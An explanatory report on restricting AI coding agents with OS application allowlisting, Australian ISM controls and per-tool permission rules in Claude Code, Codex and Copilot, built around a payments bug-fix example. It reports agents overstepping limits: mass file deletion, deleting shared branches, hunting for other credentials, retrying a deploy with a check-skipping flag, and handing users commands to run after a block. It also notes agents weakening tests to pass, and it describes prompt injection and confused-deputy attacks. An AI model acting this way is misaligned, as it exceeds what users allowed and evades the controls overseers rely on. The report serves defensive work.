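# Application control and privilege restriction for AI coding agents

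## What a coding agent can do on a computer, and what can go wrong

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use the network to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it on the developer's machine or a cloud server, often taking dozens of actions.

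Application control and privilege restriction limit those actions by determining which programs may run, which files and network addresses a program can reach, which credentials it holds, and which changes need a person's approval. Administrators developed most of these controls for office computers and servers before language models existed. They are awkward to apply to a coding agent because its next action depends on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

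### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for the command-line version of Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for a specific action, such as running a shell command in a given folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

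Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of fixing failing tests, for which Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Some tools come with the harness, and others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

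The model never touches the computer directly. Ordinary code sits between a proposed tool call and its execution, and that code, or the operating system beneath it, can refuse the call. The result of each call goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions, so text in a file can affect what the agent does next. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the labels only influence the model and don't prevent this.

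### Inherited permissions

When a developer starts a program, the operating system runs it under the developer's user account, and anything that program starts normally runs under the same account. The operating system checks what the account may do but cannot check whether a person or a model chose to do it. So, unless somebody has set further limits, an agent's shell command can read the developer's private files, use the access keys and cloud tokens stored on the machine, and contact any server the machine can reach. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Claude Code's permission settings restrict what it can do without approval, but they don't reduce the access it inherits from the developer's account.

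*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for access that a program has because of where it runs, regardless of its purpose. This authority can extend beyond the agent's own machine. An agent in a tightly restricted container may still be able to trigger a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and deploys a company's code. The pipeline often holds production credentials that the container lacks, so the agent can use them indirectly.

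OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let their agents act with full permissions and little oversight. An attacker who influences such an agent can do as much damage as one who has taken over the developer's workstation.

### Four sources of harm

An agent can misjudge what its own command will do. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment. It treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. The project's version history was unrecoverable too. No attacker was involved, and a person watching would have had very little time to step in.

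**Prompt injection** is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. OWASP lists bug reports, review comments, documentation, error messages, release notes and web pages as material that can carry it. Anyone on the internet can write several of these, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

Filtering out such text is hard because agents need to take direction from what they read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. An agent summarising one bug report may also reasonably follow a link to another. An attack differs in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor information about the text's origin.

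Measured success rates for prompt injection vary widely. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs, and in five of ten with a content filter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much lower rates. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions before they run. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's comparable review mode and 19.03% with full access. Without such review, attempts against the latest Claude models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models rather than the review.

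These results are good, but they come from a fixed set of attacks tuned in advance against an older Claude model. An attacker who can study the current system and keep trying is harder to defend against. Christodorescu and colleagues consider defences brittle against such attackers if they depend on the model recognising malicious instructions.

**Malicious packages and tools.** Developers build software from packages, reusable code that they download from public registries, and installing a package can run its code immediately. Models sometimes suggest package names that don't exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these names and register malicious packages under them. MCP servers carry a similar risk. Their tool descriptions enter the model's prompt and can contain injected instructions, and a server's operator can change what a tool does after the developer has approved it. Once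 a malicious package is running, its code does what its author wrote regardless of the model's judgement, so better resistance to prompt injection leaves much of this problem in place.

**Exceeding the task.** Sometimes an agent understands the goal and goes further than its user would have allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from an internal incident log:

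- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent matched a pattern against the branches on the shared server and issued a delete.
- An agent met a login error and, without asking, searched the machine's settings for other credentials that might work.
- A deployment failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

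Each of these looks like sensible problem-solving up to the point where it crosses a line nobody had spelled out. (A model that pursued a goal of its own would also belong here. Anthropic lists that as a separate threat.)

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the rate across all sessions is presumably far lower.

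The four sources can combine, as when injected text leads an agent to install a malicious package. A control that blocks an action works the same way regardless of which source caused the action.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a program or user only the access its present task needs. This is fairly manageable for a phone app, because the app does a fixed set of things, its developer declares the permissions it requires, and others can check the code against that declaration. An agent's tasks are not fixed. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site for hosting code). The right permissions would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different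 permissions, but its prompt now contains text from the issue, which might be hostile. Clearing the prompt before working out the new permissions is safe but discards everything the agent has learned.

Even a rough version of the principle helps, though. In Goel's experiment, the agent leaked secrets in all ten runs when they were in its environment and in none of the ten runs after they were removed. This is expected, because an agent can't leak a credential it doesn't have. The content filter against injected instructions did much worse. Ten runs per condition with one model aren't enough to establish a leak rate.

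Excess access also allows an attack called the confused deputy, in which someone with less access misuses a trusted program that has more. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026, includes a worked scenario of this attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

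In the scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The organisation detects the attack late because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

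A coding agent can end up acting for anyone whose text it reads. For example, a stranger with no other access to a company's systems may be able to post a bug report. If the agent reads the report and follows instructions in it, the agent can use the developer's credentials and submit code on the stranger's behalf. Checking the agent's identity doesn't prevent this, because the agent is authorized to use that access. The company has to reduce the agent's access or prevent the stranger's text from directing it.

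### A running example: a bug in a payments service

Suppose a company runs a payments service, and someone reports in a public issue (an entry in the project's online bug tracker) that the service sometimes rounds refunds incorrectly. A developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent does six things:

1. It reads the issue. Whoever wrote the issue could have hidden instructions in it.
2. It installs a library for decimal arithmetic. The library might be an impostor, and its installation script may run at once.
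3. It edits the refund code, and perhaps some files that have nothing to do with refunds.
4. It runs the tests, which also runs the new library. If a test fails, the agent could weaken or delete the test instead of correcting the code.
5. It changes the build workflow, the file that tells the company's build servers what to run, so that they install the library too. Those servers may hold credentials that the developer's laptop doesn't.
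6. It opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main code. A reviewer who is thinking about refunds may overlook the change to the workflow. OWASP calls missed edits of this sort the most common review failure with coding agents.

Each control applies at a particular point in this sequence. Source trust levels apply when the agent reads the issue, and limit what a stranger's text can lead it to do. Command rules inside the agent tool apply just before each command, and could make the agent ask the developer before it installs anything. Application allowlisting, under which the operating system runs only approved programs, can stop an unapproved program that the library tries to start. A sandbox, which is enforced outside the model and limits what a process can reach, can keep the installation and the tests away from the developer's keys. Scoped credentials limit which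 repositories the agent can change when it submits its work. An approval gate holds the new build workflow until an authorised person accepts it.

### Limits on the agent and assurance about the software

Those controls limit what the agent and its tools may do while producing code, but they don't make the code itself secure. Even if they all worked perfectly, the new refund code could still let a customer claim the same refund twice. The tests in the example don't establish that the code is secure either. OWASP warns that a passing test suite provides no independent assurance if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. That assurance has to come from a secure development lifecycle, meaning security work from requirements through to repair. Conversely, an agent can write flawless code and still leak a password in the process.

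Both concerns appear in the Information Security Manual (ISM), the Australian Signals Directorate's catalogue of numbered security controls. The directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) sets out six steps for applying it. Organisations define a system and the harm its compromise would cause, select controls, implement them, assess whether they work, have a senior officer decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and then monitor the system. Organisations have to follow the ISM only if legislation or a lawful direction compels them to, and the directorate describes the controls as a baseline, not an exhaustive list.

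The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), a chapter of the ISM, cover AI-assisted and AI-driven development as well as human work. Control ISM-2113, on what AI applications may do unsupervised, used to recommend that they flag risky actions for human approval. The Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) revised it to recommend that they require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

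The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, go further in their May 2026 guidance. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this advice rules out the running example, because work on a payments service is sensitive and not low-risk. It would also rule out much of what companies now do with coding agents.

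The advice is more workable if read as applying to each action rather than to the whole project. Drafting a refund fix on a separate branch with test data is easy to undo, but changing what the build servers run when deployment credentials are within reach may not be. The guidance partly supports this reading. The agencies want mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself, and they want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. In the example, the agent would move into riskier work at step five, halfway through what looked like a routine bug fix.

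## Application allowlisting in the operating system

Most computers will run any program that antivirus software doesn't recognise as malicious. With application control, also called allowlisting, the operating system runs only programs that an administrator has approved. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011) ranks it among the most effective ways to secure a system. It is one of the Essential Eight, the directorate's short list of priority defences. Gliddon (2026) reports in *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* that the directorate is now extending the list with a new "Essentials" series.

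The directorate requires application control to ensure that only approved software runs, however it reached the machine. It doesn't count a software portal, a web filter or a cloud reputation check as application control, though these may keep some bad software away. Application control is attractive for coding agents because they can fetch software by many routes. But allowlisting works best where ordinary users run programs that somebody else wrote.

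### How the check works

When a user or a running program tries to start another program, the operating system checks the file before any of its code runs. It identifies the file by a cryptographic hash of its contents, by its publisher's signing certificate, or by its location on the disk. It then allows or blocks the file according to its rules and logs the decision. Libraries go through the same check when a program loads them.

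Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes the fixed order in which Windows applies its rules. Windows checks deny rules first, then allow rules. If neither matches, it can check for a record that a trusted installer put the file there, or use Microsoft's reputation service, if the administrator has turned those options on. A file that still has no match doesn't run.

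The Australian Signals Directorate wants each allowlisting log entry to include the file's name, the time and the username. These entries reveal less about an agent than about a person. If an agent works under a developer's account, its entries carry the developer's username, and an entry for Python shows only that Python started, not what the script did. In September 2026 the directorate added control ISM-2133, which recommends giving every AI agent its own identity. That would at least separate the agent's entries from the developer's.

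Few organisations know in advance every program their staff use, so allowlisting usually starts in audit mode, where everything runs and the system logs what it would have blocked. Microsoft gives the example of a department that installs all its usual software on a reference server, generates rules from it, adds whatever the audit log shows it missed, and only then enforces the rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026), the ISM chapter on application control, describe a more secure method, which is to work out what the business needs instead of approving whatever is already on the machine. The difference matters more when an agent is in use, because the audit log will list anything the agent tried to run, and an administrator who approves the whole list may approve a malicious package's program.

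### Hash, publisher and path rules

ISM-0955 recommends that organisations implement application control with hash rules, publisher certificate rules or path rules. Many combine them.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file's contents. If the contents change, so does the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. A hash rule therefore approves exactly one version of one file, whatever its name or location. Hash rules need upkeep because every update produces a new hash, which needs a new rule. Windows reduces this work slightly by leaving the digital signature out of the calculation, so re-signing an unchanged program doesn't require a new rule.

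Publisher rules rely on code signing. According to Microsoft, a signature ties a file to a company or an individual developer and lets the system verify that nobody has altered the file since its publisher signed it. A rule that approves a publisher keeps working when the program updates or moves to another folder, so Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker Rules* recommends publisher rules wherever possible. However, trusting a publisher can mean trusting everything it has signed, including old versions with known flaws. To narrow that trust, ISM-1471 recommends that publisher rules specify the product as well as the company, and Windows rules can also set a minimum version. Publisher rules don't work for unsigned software, which includes a good deal of open-source code.

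A path rule approves whatever is in a given folder. It needs very little upkeep, but it doesn't check the files themselves, so its protection depends on who can write to the folder. ISM-1392 recommends that only approved users can modify approved files and write to approved folders, and ISM-1746 applies the same limit to changing their permissions. Windows is stricter by default. At run time, it ignores a path rule if anyone other than an administrator can write to the folder, though an administrator can turn this check off.

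Path rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. The directorate's sample rules for AppLocker, the older of two Windows products, approve scripts in the main Windows folder but exclude eleven locations inside it, most of which ordinary users may be able to write to. For organisations following the ISM, Microsoft recommends publisher rules or hashes and doesn't mention paths. The directorate accepts well-protected paths but rules out file names, package names and other attributes that are easy to change.

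ISM-1657 sets the scope of all these rules. It recommends restricting executables, libraries, scripts, installers and a few Windows-specific formats to a set the organisation has approved. Two other controls concern upkeep and exceptions, and both are awkward on a developer's machine:

- ISM-1582 recommends validating the rules at least once a year. That suits an office computer better than a machine whose tools change every week.
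- ISM-0846 recommends that users can't disable or bypass application control and have no exemption from it, except when they use local administrator accounts or emergency "break glass" accounts. Many developers have administrator rights on their own machines, and an agent started from such an account falls within the exception.

The Essential Eight introduces these requirements in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate's planning template *Application control* shows that, for workstations, Maturity Level One covers user profiles and temporary folders, Level Two adds all other locations, and Level Three adds drivers. Australian government organisations under the national protective security framework must reach Level Two. A developer's project folder is usually inside the user profile, so even Level One covers where a coding agent does most of its work. Timely analysis of workstation logs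 is required only at Level Three, so an organisation at Level Two could have a full record of an agent's blocked attempts that nobody has read.

### Products for Windows, Linux and macOS

The current Windows allowlisting product is App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC). Its predecessor, AppLocker, now receives only security fixes, according to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*. By default, App Control policies restrict only kernel code, such as drivers, and an administrator has to turn on an option to restrict ordinary programs too. App Control can use virtualisation to stop an attacker with administrator rights from disabling it.

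On Linux, the directorate points to fapolicyd, the File Access Policy Daemon. It can approve a file by its path, hash or type, or because the system's package manager installed it. That last test works well for software from the Linux distribution, but it doesn't cover libraries that a developer downloads with a programming language's package manager.

Gatekeeper, which is built into macOS, checks that downloaded apps have a valid developer signature and have passed Apple's malware scan. It accepts apps from any developer who meets those conditions, so it does not limit users to programs their organisation has approved. Companies that want an allowlist usually add a tool such as Santa, an open-source project that began at Google and can block every program except those with an approved hash or signing identity.

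### What allowlisting stops

In *Taking Control of Agentic AI Workers with a Prevention First Approach*, Airlock Digital, which sells allowlisting software, demonstrates how an allowlist handles a persistent agent. A user told a Codex agent to install a PDF reader that the organisation hadn't approved. A specific rule blocked the Windows package installer, so the agent downloaded the reader from its website and tried several ways of starting it. It then downloaded a portable version that needs no installation. Neither version ran, because no rule approved them. The agent could still download the programs and copy files into the user's folder, because it could do both with programs that were already approved.

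This vendor demonstration covers only one task, so it gives no success rate, but it illustrates the advantage of blocking by default. The rule against the package installer blocked one route, but the agent found others within minutes. The allowlist blocked every route because each one ended in an attempt to start an unapproved program.

The same mechanism stops staff from running agent tools that their employer hasn't approved, as long as each tool is its own executable. Some agents come as scripts for Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript. The operating system then identifies only Node.js, which most web developers need. Browser and editor extensions are a similar problem because they run inside an approved program. Products can add separate checks for extensions, and Airlock's checks can block AI extensions in Edge, Chrome and Firefox. Pomaranski's *Applying ThreatLocker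 to agentic AI tools* describes policies from another vendor that list the Codex extension for Visual Studio Code and 19 groups of MCP server software as items to approve.

Allowlisting also hinders malicious packages that work in stages. Commonly, a short installation script downloads a larger program and starts it. The allowlist would block the larger program, though the script may already have run.

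### Interpreters and compilers

Interpreters such as Python, Node.js and PowerShell read source code and carry it out directly. The operating system treats the interpreter as the program and the source code as a file it opens, like a document in a word processor. An allowlist that approves Python therefore approves any Python code the agent writes. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business* states that a policy allowing an interpreter that doesn't consult App Control implicitly allows every script that interpreter runs. Many third-party Python and Java engines don't consult App Control.

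A compiler turns source code into a new executable file. The allowlist blocks this file because its hash is new, it usually has no signature, and it is in a folder the developer can write to, even though running it may be the purpose of the task.

Both problems appear in the running example. Suppose the developer has a Windows laptop and the payments service is written mainly in Python, with one part in C#. The new decimal library includes a compiled component for speed, and the agent has to compile a test program for the C# part.

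| File | Hash rules | Publisher rules | Path rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Runs until its next update | Runs if an approved publisher signed it | Runs from a protected folder |
| Refund code and tests in Python | No check | No check | No check |
| Compiled component of the new library | Needs a new rule for each version | Needs a signature from an approved publisher | Doesn't load from the project folder |
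| Test program the agent compiles | Needs a new rule after each change | Needs a signature on each build | Doesn't run from the project folder |

When the agent installs the library, Python's package manager and any installation script in the library can run because both are Python code. If the library is an impostor written entirely in Python, its script can read the developer's keys and send them away without starting a new program. The real library, however, may fail because the allowlist blocks its compiled component.

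An administrator who gets enough complaints about this will be tempted to approve the whole project folder, but Windows ignores such a rule by default because the developer can write to the folder. ISM-1392 is less strict, since it refers to "approved users" and an organisation could decide that the developer is one. But the agent writes files with the developer's account, so the rule would then allow anything the agent builds or downloads in the folder to run, including the PDF reader from Airlock's demonstration.

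ThreatLocker, the company whose policies Pomaranski describes, leaves tools stored inside individual projects out of its shared policies. Their locations vary so much that a rule would be either too narrow to be useful or too permissive to be safe. The company's Claude Code policy does approve Git, Python and Node.js, which are sensible choices for a developer but also let the agent run almost any code it can write.

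Approved programs can do harm with no new code at all. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of source code, can list the branches in a shared repository and can also delete them. Allowlisting checks which program starts and usually ignores what the command tells it to do. (Rules inside the agent tool can distinguish the two commands.)

Standard advice on allowlisting is to block the built-in programs that attackers use to run other code. ISM-1544 recommends adopting Microsoft's list of them. In March 2025 Microsoft named PowerShell, the Windows script host and MSBuild, its tool for compiling software, as programs to block unless the business needs them. *Disable or Restrict Microsoft Build Engine (MSBuild.exe) (CM0130)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a similar countermeasure for MSBuild. This advice suits an accounts department, but a C#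 developer uses MSBuild, directly or indirectly, for most builds. The exceptions therefore go to development machines, where coding agents run.

ISM-1657 covers scripts, and although the directorate's examples are all Windows script formats, the control's wording doesn't exclude Python. On a literal reading, an agent breaches the control when it runs a test script it has just written, unless the organisation approved that script in advance. Ordinary allowlisting on Windows can't enforce this for Python. An organisation that has to meet the control would need to document an exception or move the work somewhere with different rules.

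### The "human users" wording

In the June edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026), ISM-1491 recommended preventing "unprivileged users" from running script execution engines, including PowerShell and Command Prompt. Since September 2026 it has referred only to "unprivileged human users". The directorate's list of changes records the same change from "users" to "human users" in 37 controls and gives no reason for it. These controls include ISM-1592, on installing unapproved applications, and ISM-0382, on uninstalling or disabling approved ones.

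The Australian Signals Directorate's current *Cyber security terminology* (2026) defines a user as a human or non-human actor with authorised access to a system, and gives an AI agent as an example of a non-human user. This makes it fairly clear that ISM-1491 doesn't cover an agent that has its own unprivileged account. ISM-2133, a newer control, encourages giving agents such accounts, so an organisation that follows it takes its agents outside the wording of ISM-1491.

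The result is less clear when an agent runs under the developer's account. The control applies to the developer because they are a human user, and a rule that blocks PowerShell for their account also blocks it for the agent.

The change doesn't exempt agents from application control. ISM-1657 restricts what may run without mentioning who starts it, and ISM-0846 still refers to "users", which by definition includes agents. (The directorate also reworded ISM-0846 in September, but lists that edit among those that don't change a control's intent.) The gap in ISM-1592 may therefore matter little in practice, because although an agent might install an unapproved application, ISM-1657 would still call for blocking it. The gap in ISM-1491 matters more, because script engines are approved programs on many machines. An organisation could set its own policy of blocking them for its agents' accounts,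 but a coding agent needs a shell for much of its work.

### Possible remedies

Some interpreters help enforce the allowlist. Under script enforcement on Windows, PowerShell checks each script with App Control before running it. If the policy doesn't approve the script, PowerShell still runs it, but in Constrained Language Mode, which permits ordinary commands but blocks most direct access to the system's programming interfaces. The older Windows Script Host doesn't run unapproved scripts. App Control doesn't check Command Prompt's batch files, but it does check the programs they try to start. Because the interpreter enforces the policy, the log can record a script as "blocked" when it ran with restrictions.

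Script enforcement is useful on office computers, where staff rarely write scripts, but much less useful for a coding agent. It doesn't cover Python or Node.js unless the installed version supports App Control. Even if it covered every interpreter, a script the agent had just written wouldn't be on the allowlist, just as a newly compiled program wouldn't be, so the agent couldn't run its own tests.

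Constrained Language Mode avoids that deadlock by letting unapproved scripts run with fewer powers, and ISM-1622 recommends it for PowerShell. It blocks several techniques that malware relies on, but ordinary file commands still work, so an agent that misunderstood its task could delete a folder of working files.

Rules based on the parent process, the program that starts another program, come closer to separating the agent from the developer. App Control can allow Command Prompt to run only when a particular program starts it. Airlock recommends restricting which programs an agent may start, and ThreatLocker's product can also limit which files and internet addresses an approved application reaches. With rules like these, a developer could use a remote-connection tool that the agent on the same machine can't start.

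The rules still have to allow an interpreter and a shell, because the agent needs them to run tests. A program can also run without the agent as its parent process if the developer starts it. In a second Airlock demonstration, the rules stopped an agent from opening a connection to a server, and the agent then gave the user the commands to run by hand. A developer in a hurry may well paste them in. Likewise, the developer may later run a test file that the agent has edited, and it would run under the developer's more permissive rules.

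Windows also has a form of trust by parent process called a managed installer. As Microsoft describes it, the administrator names a software distribution tool, and Windows tags the files that tool installs so that policies can trust them. This saves a lot of work when the IT department chooses what to distribute. Giving the same status to a coding agent, or to a package manager under its control, would be a mistake, because Windows would also tag an impostor library that it installed.

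Signing local builds would let the agent's compiled programs satisfy a publisher rule. Microsoft already pushes developers to sign their apps through Smart App Control, its application control feature for consumers. *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* says users can't make an exception for a single app and suggests asking its developer to sign it.

For an agent's test builds, the value of code signing depends on who controls the signing key. If a person has to sign each build, the agent will spend most of its time waiting. An agent that can use the key freely can sign a downloaded program as easily as its own, so the signature proves very little. A compromise is a separate signing service that accepts only the compiler's output. This would let local builds run and block ready-made programs from the internet, but it would also sign any harmful code the agent compiled.

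Separate development machines seem the most practical of these remedies. Microsoft suggests using App Control's supplemental policies for team-specific exceptions to an organisation-wide policy. A company could use them to apply loose rules to a few machines set aside for agents and keep strict rules everywhere else. Strict rules are easiest to maintain on production servers, where the set of programs changes only at each release.

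In the running example, the agent would fix the refund code on a development machine with no customer data or production credentials. The company's build server would sign finished releases after review, and the production servers would run only approved interpreters and signed programs. Neither the agent's test program nor any program the impostor library tried to download could run there. But if the reviewer missed the impostor, its Python code would reach production in the release, and the approved interpreter would run it.

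Allowlisting would do little to restrain the agent on the development machine. Protection there would instead come from its sandbox and credentials, which limit what the machine can reach.

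## Allow, ask and deny rules inside the agent

Rules inside the agent tool can distinguish between two commands that use the same program, which application allowlisting usually can't. For example, they can let an agent list Git branches freely but make it ask before it changes the shared server. The harness enforces these rules before it carries out a tool call, but it doesn't enforce written instructions to the model. Anthropic explains that such instructions influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

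### From tool call to decision

A tool call specifies a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool with a command, or the editing tool with a file path and new text. The harness compares the call with its rules. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the harness wait for the developer's approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. If no rule matches, the harness applies a default.

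One shell line can contain several commands, so Claude Code splits the line and checks each part. For example, `make test && git push` runs a project's tests and, if they pass, sends the code to the shared server. Claude Code runs the line without a prompt only if it can allow every part. If any part matches a deny rule, it blocks the line, and if any part matches an ask rule, it prompts the user. In its Manual mode, Claude Code also asks about any command it can't fully parse.

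Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. If a deny rule covers all AWS commands, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect. An administrator who wants an exception has to narrow the deny rule.

A short rule set for the payments service might look like this, if the team keeps its build workflow in a folder called `ci`:

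```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(make test)", "Bash(git log *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(pip install *)", "Bash(git push *)", "Edit(/ci/**)"],
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, and an asterisk stands for any text. The agent can run the tests without approval, but it has to ask before it installs the decimal library, pushes its branch or edits the build workflow. It can't use Claude Code's file tools to read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

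Edits to the refund code match none of these rules, so the session's mode determines what happens. In manual mode, the agent asks before making the edit. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes a mode that accepts edits in the working folder and one that blocks anything the developer hasn't approved in advance.

Codex already runs ordinary commands in a sandbox, so it uses rules differently. OpenAI's *Rules* describes them as a way to control which commands may run outside the sandbox. Each rule gives the opening words of a command and one of three decisions: forbidden, prompt or allow. If several rules match, the strictest applies. "Allow" permits more here than in Claude Code, because it removes the sandbox as well as the prompt. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company's rules for its own engineers let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval,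 and either require approval for specific dangerous ones or block them.

Codex splits simple chains of commands much as Claude Code does. But if a script uses variables, redirection or loops, Codex treats the whole script as one shell command, so rules for the individual programs inside it don't match. Administrators can cover this case by requiring approval for shell scripts in general, as OpenAI does in a sample policy.

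The Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a simpler system for terminal commands. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes rules with the value true, which approve a command automatically, and rules with the value false, which require approval. If both match, the false rule takes precedence, but it doesn't block the command. Copilot can also approve read-only and sandboxed commands before it checks the rules, so those commands run without a prompt even if a false rule matches.

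| Agent tool | Order of precedence | Effect of the strictest rule | Default when no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, ask, allow | Refuses the call | Manual mode asks, except for read-only actions |
| Codex | Forbidden, prompt, allow | Refuses the request | The command runs in the sandbox, and leaving it needs approval |
| VS Code with Copilot | False, true | Asks the developer | Manual permissions ask, except for actions Copilot approves itself |

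These differences matter when a team copies rules from one tool to another. Docker, which makes container software, has an agent tool that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If one rule allows every Git command and another asks about `git push`, Docker's tool pushes without asking, whereas Claude Code would prompt the user.

### Tools, servers and arguments

Rules can also cover tools from MCP servers. In Claude Code, an allow rule must name a specific server but can cover all of that server's tools. Deny and ask rules can cover every server at once. Denying a whole tool also removes it from the list the model receives, so the model doesn't propose calls that the harness would refuse.

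A list of permitted tools can still leave the agent with too much power. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes between limiting which tools an agent has and limiting what it may do with each one. If a rule approves an issue-commenting tool by name alone, for example, the agent can comment on any issue the developer can reach.

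Current products support argument rules unevenly. Claude Code can restrict its web-fetching tool to named sites, which works well because the site is a separate, well-defined part of the request. Its settings files can't restrict an MCP tool's arguments, and Claude Code skips any rule that specifies them. An organisation can fill this gap with a hook, its own program that Claude Code runs before a tool call. The hook can refuse the call, but if it approves, deny and ask rules still apply.

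Codex requires approval for a call to an MCP tool labeled as destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This helps with servers that label their tools accurately, but a malicious server can omit the label.

### Managed settings

A developer can weaken the rules in their own settings, and an agent with the developer's permissions may be able to do the same. Managed settings partly address this by letting an organisation impose rules that neither the developer nor a project can loosen.

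Anthropic lists five sources of Claude Code settings, from highest to lowest priority: the organisation's managed settings, the command line, the developer's settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's general settings. For most settings, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority source, but it combines permission rules from all five. A deny rule from any source therefore blocks the calls it matches, and a project can add restrictions to the organisation's rules.

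A project can also add allow rules, which is riskier because strangers may have written the project. Claude Code applies these rules only after the developer has accepted a dialog that lists them. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except those the organisation sets. It can also disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

Claude Code supports installed extensions called mods. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block if the session has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login. With either of those in place, the deny rule still blocks the call by default.

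OpenAI is stricter in one respect. Its *Managed configuration* states that an administrator's command rules can require a prompt or forbid a command, but can't allow one. Codex combines these rules with the developer's and applies the strictest, so the developer can't loosen them. Administrators can also limit MCP servers to an approved list. Codex checks each server's name and either the command that starts it or its web address, so a different server can't pass by using an approved name.

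Codex can fetch managed rules from OpenAI's cloud service and keep a signed copy on the machine. If it has no valid copy and the download fails, it starts without the rules. A company that relies on them should probably install them on each machine instead, in a system file or through device management.

An organisation also needs rules for every agent its developers use. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the Claude and Codex agents in VS Code can't enforce Copilot's managed controls. When those controls apply, VS Code disables both agents unless an administrator makes an exception, in which case they run without the controls. Application allowlisting can help by blocking agent programs for which the organisation has no policy.

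### A command's text and its effect

A command rule checks the text of a command before it runs. The command's effect depends on how the shell interprets that text, which program the command name resolves to, and what files the program reads. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight production coding agents and found that all of them pass approved command text to a system shell. The shell then interprets the text again by its own rules, which may differ from the agent tool's. Security advisories in 2026 reported mismatches between what agent tools had checked and what ran.

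Better parsing would reduce these mismatches but wouldn't solve the more basic problem that the same command can do different things at different times. In the sample rule set, `make test` runs without a prompt. Make looks up "test" in a project file called the Makefile and runs whatever commands it finds there. Those commands may start the refund tests now, but if the agent edits the Makefile, `make test` could delete a folder or contact a server. Claude Code would still approve it, correctly under the rule, because the command's text hasn't changed.

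The company could add an ask rule for edits to the Makefile. But the tests are also code, and the agent has to edit them to do its job. A rule that lets the agent run tests it has written is close to letting it run any program it can write. An allowlist that approves Python has the same weakness.

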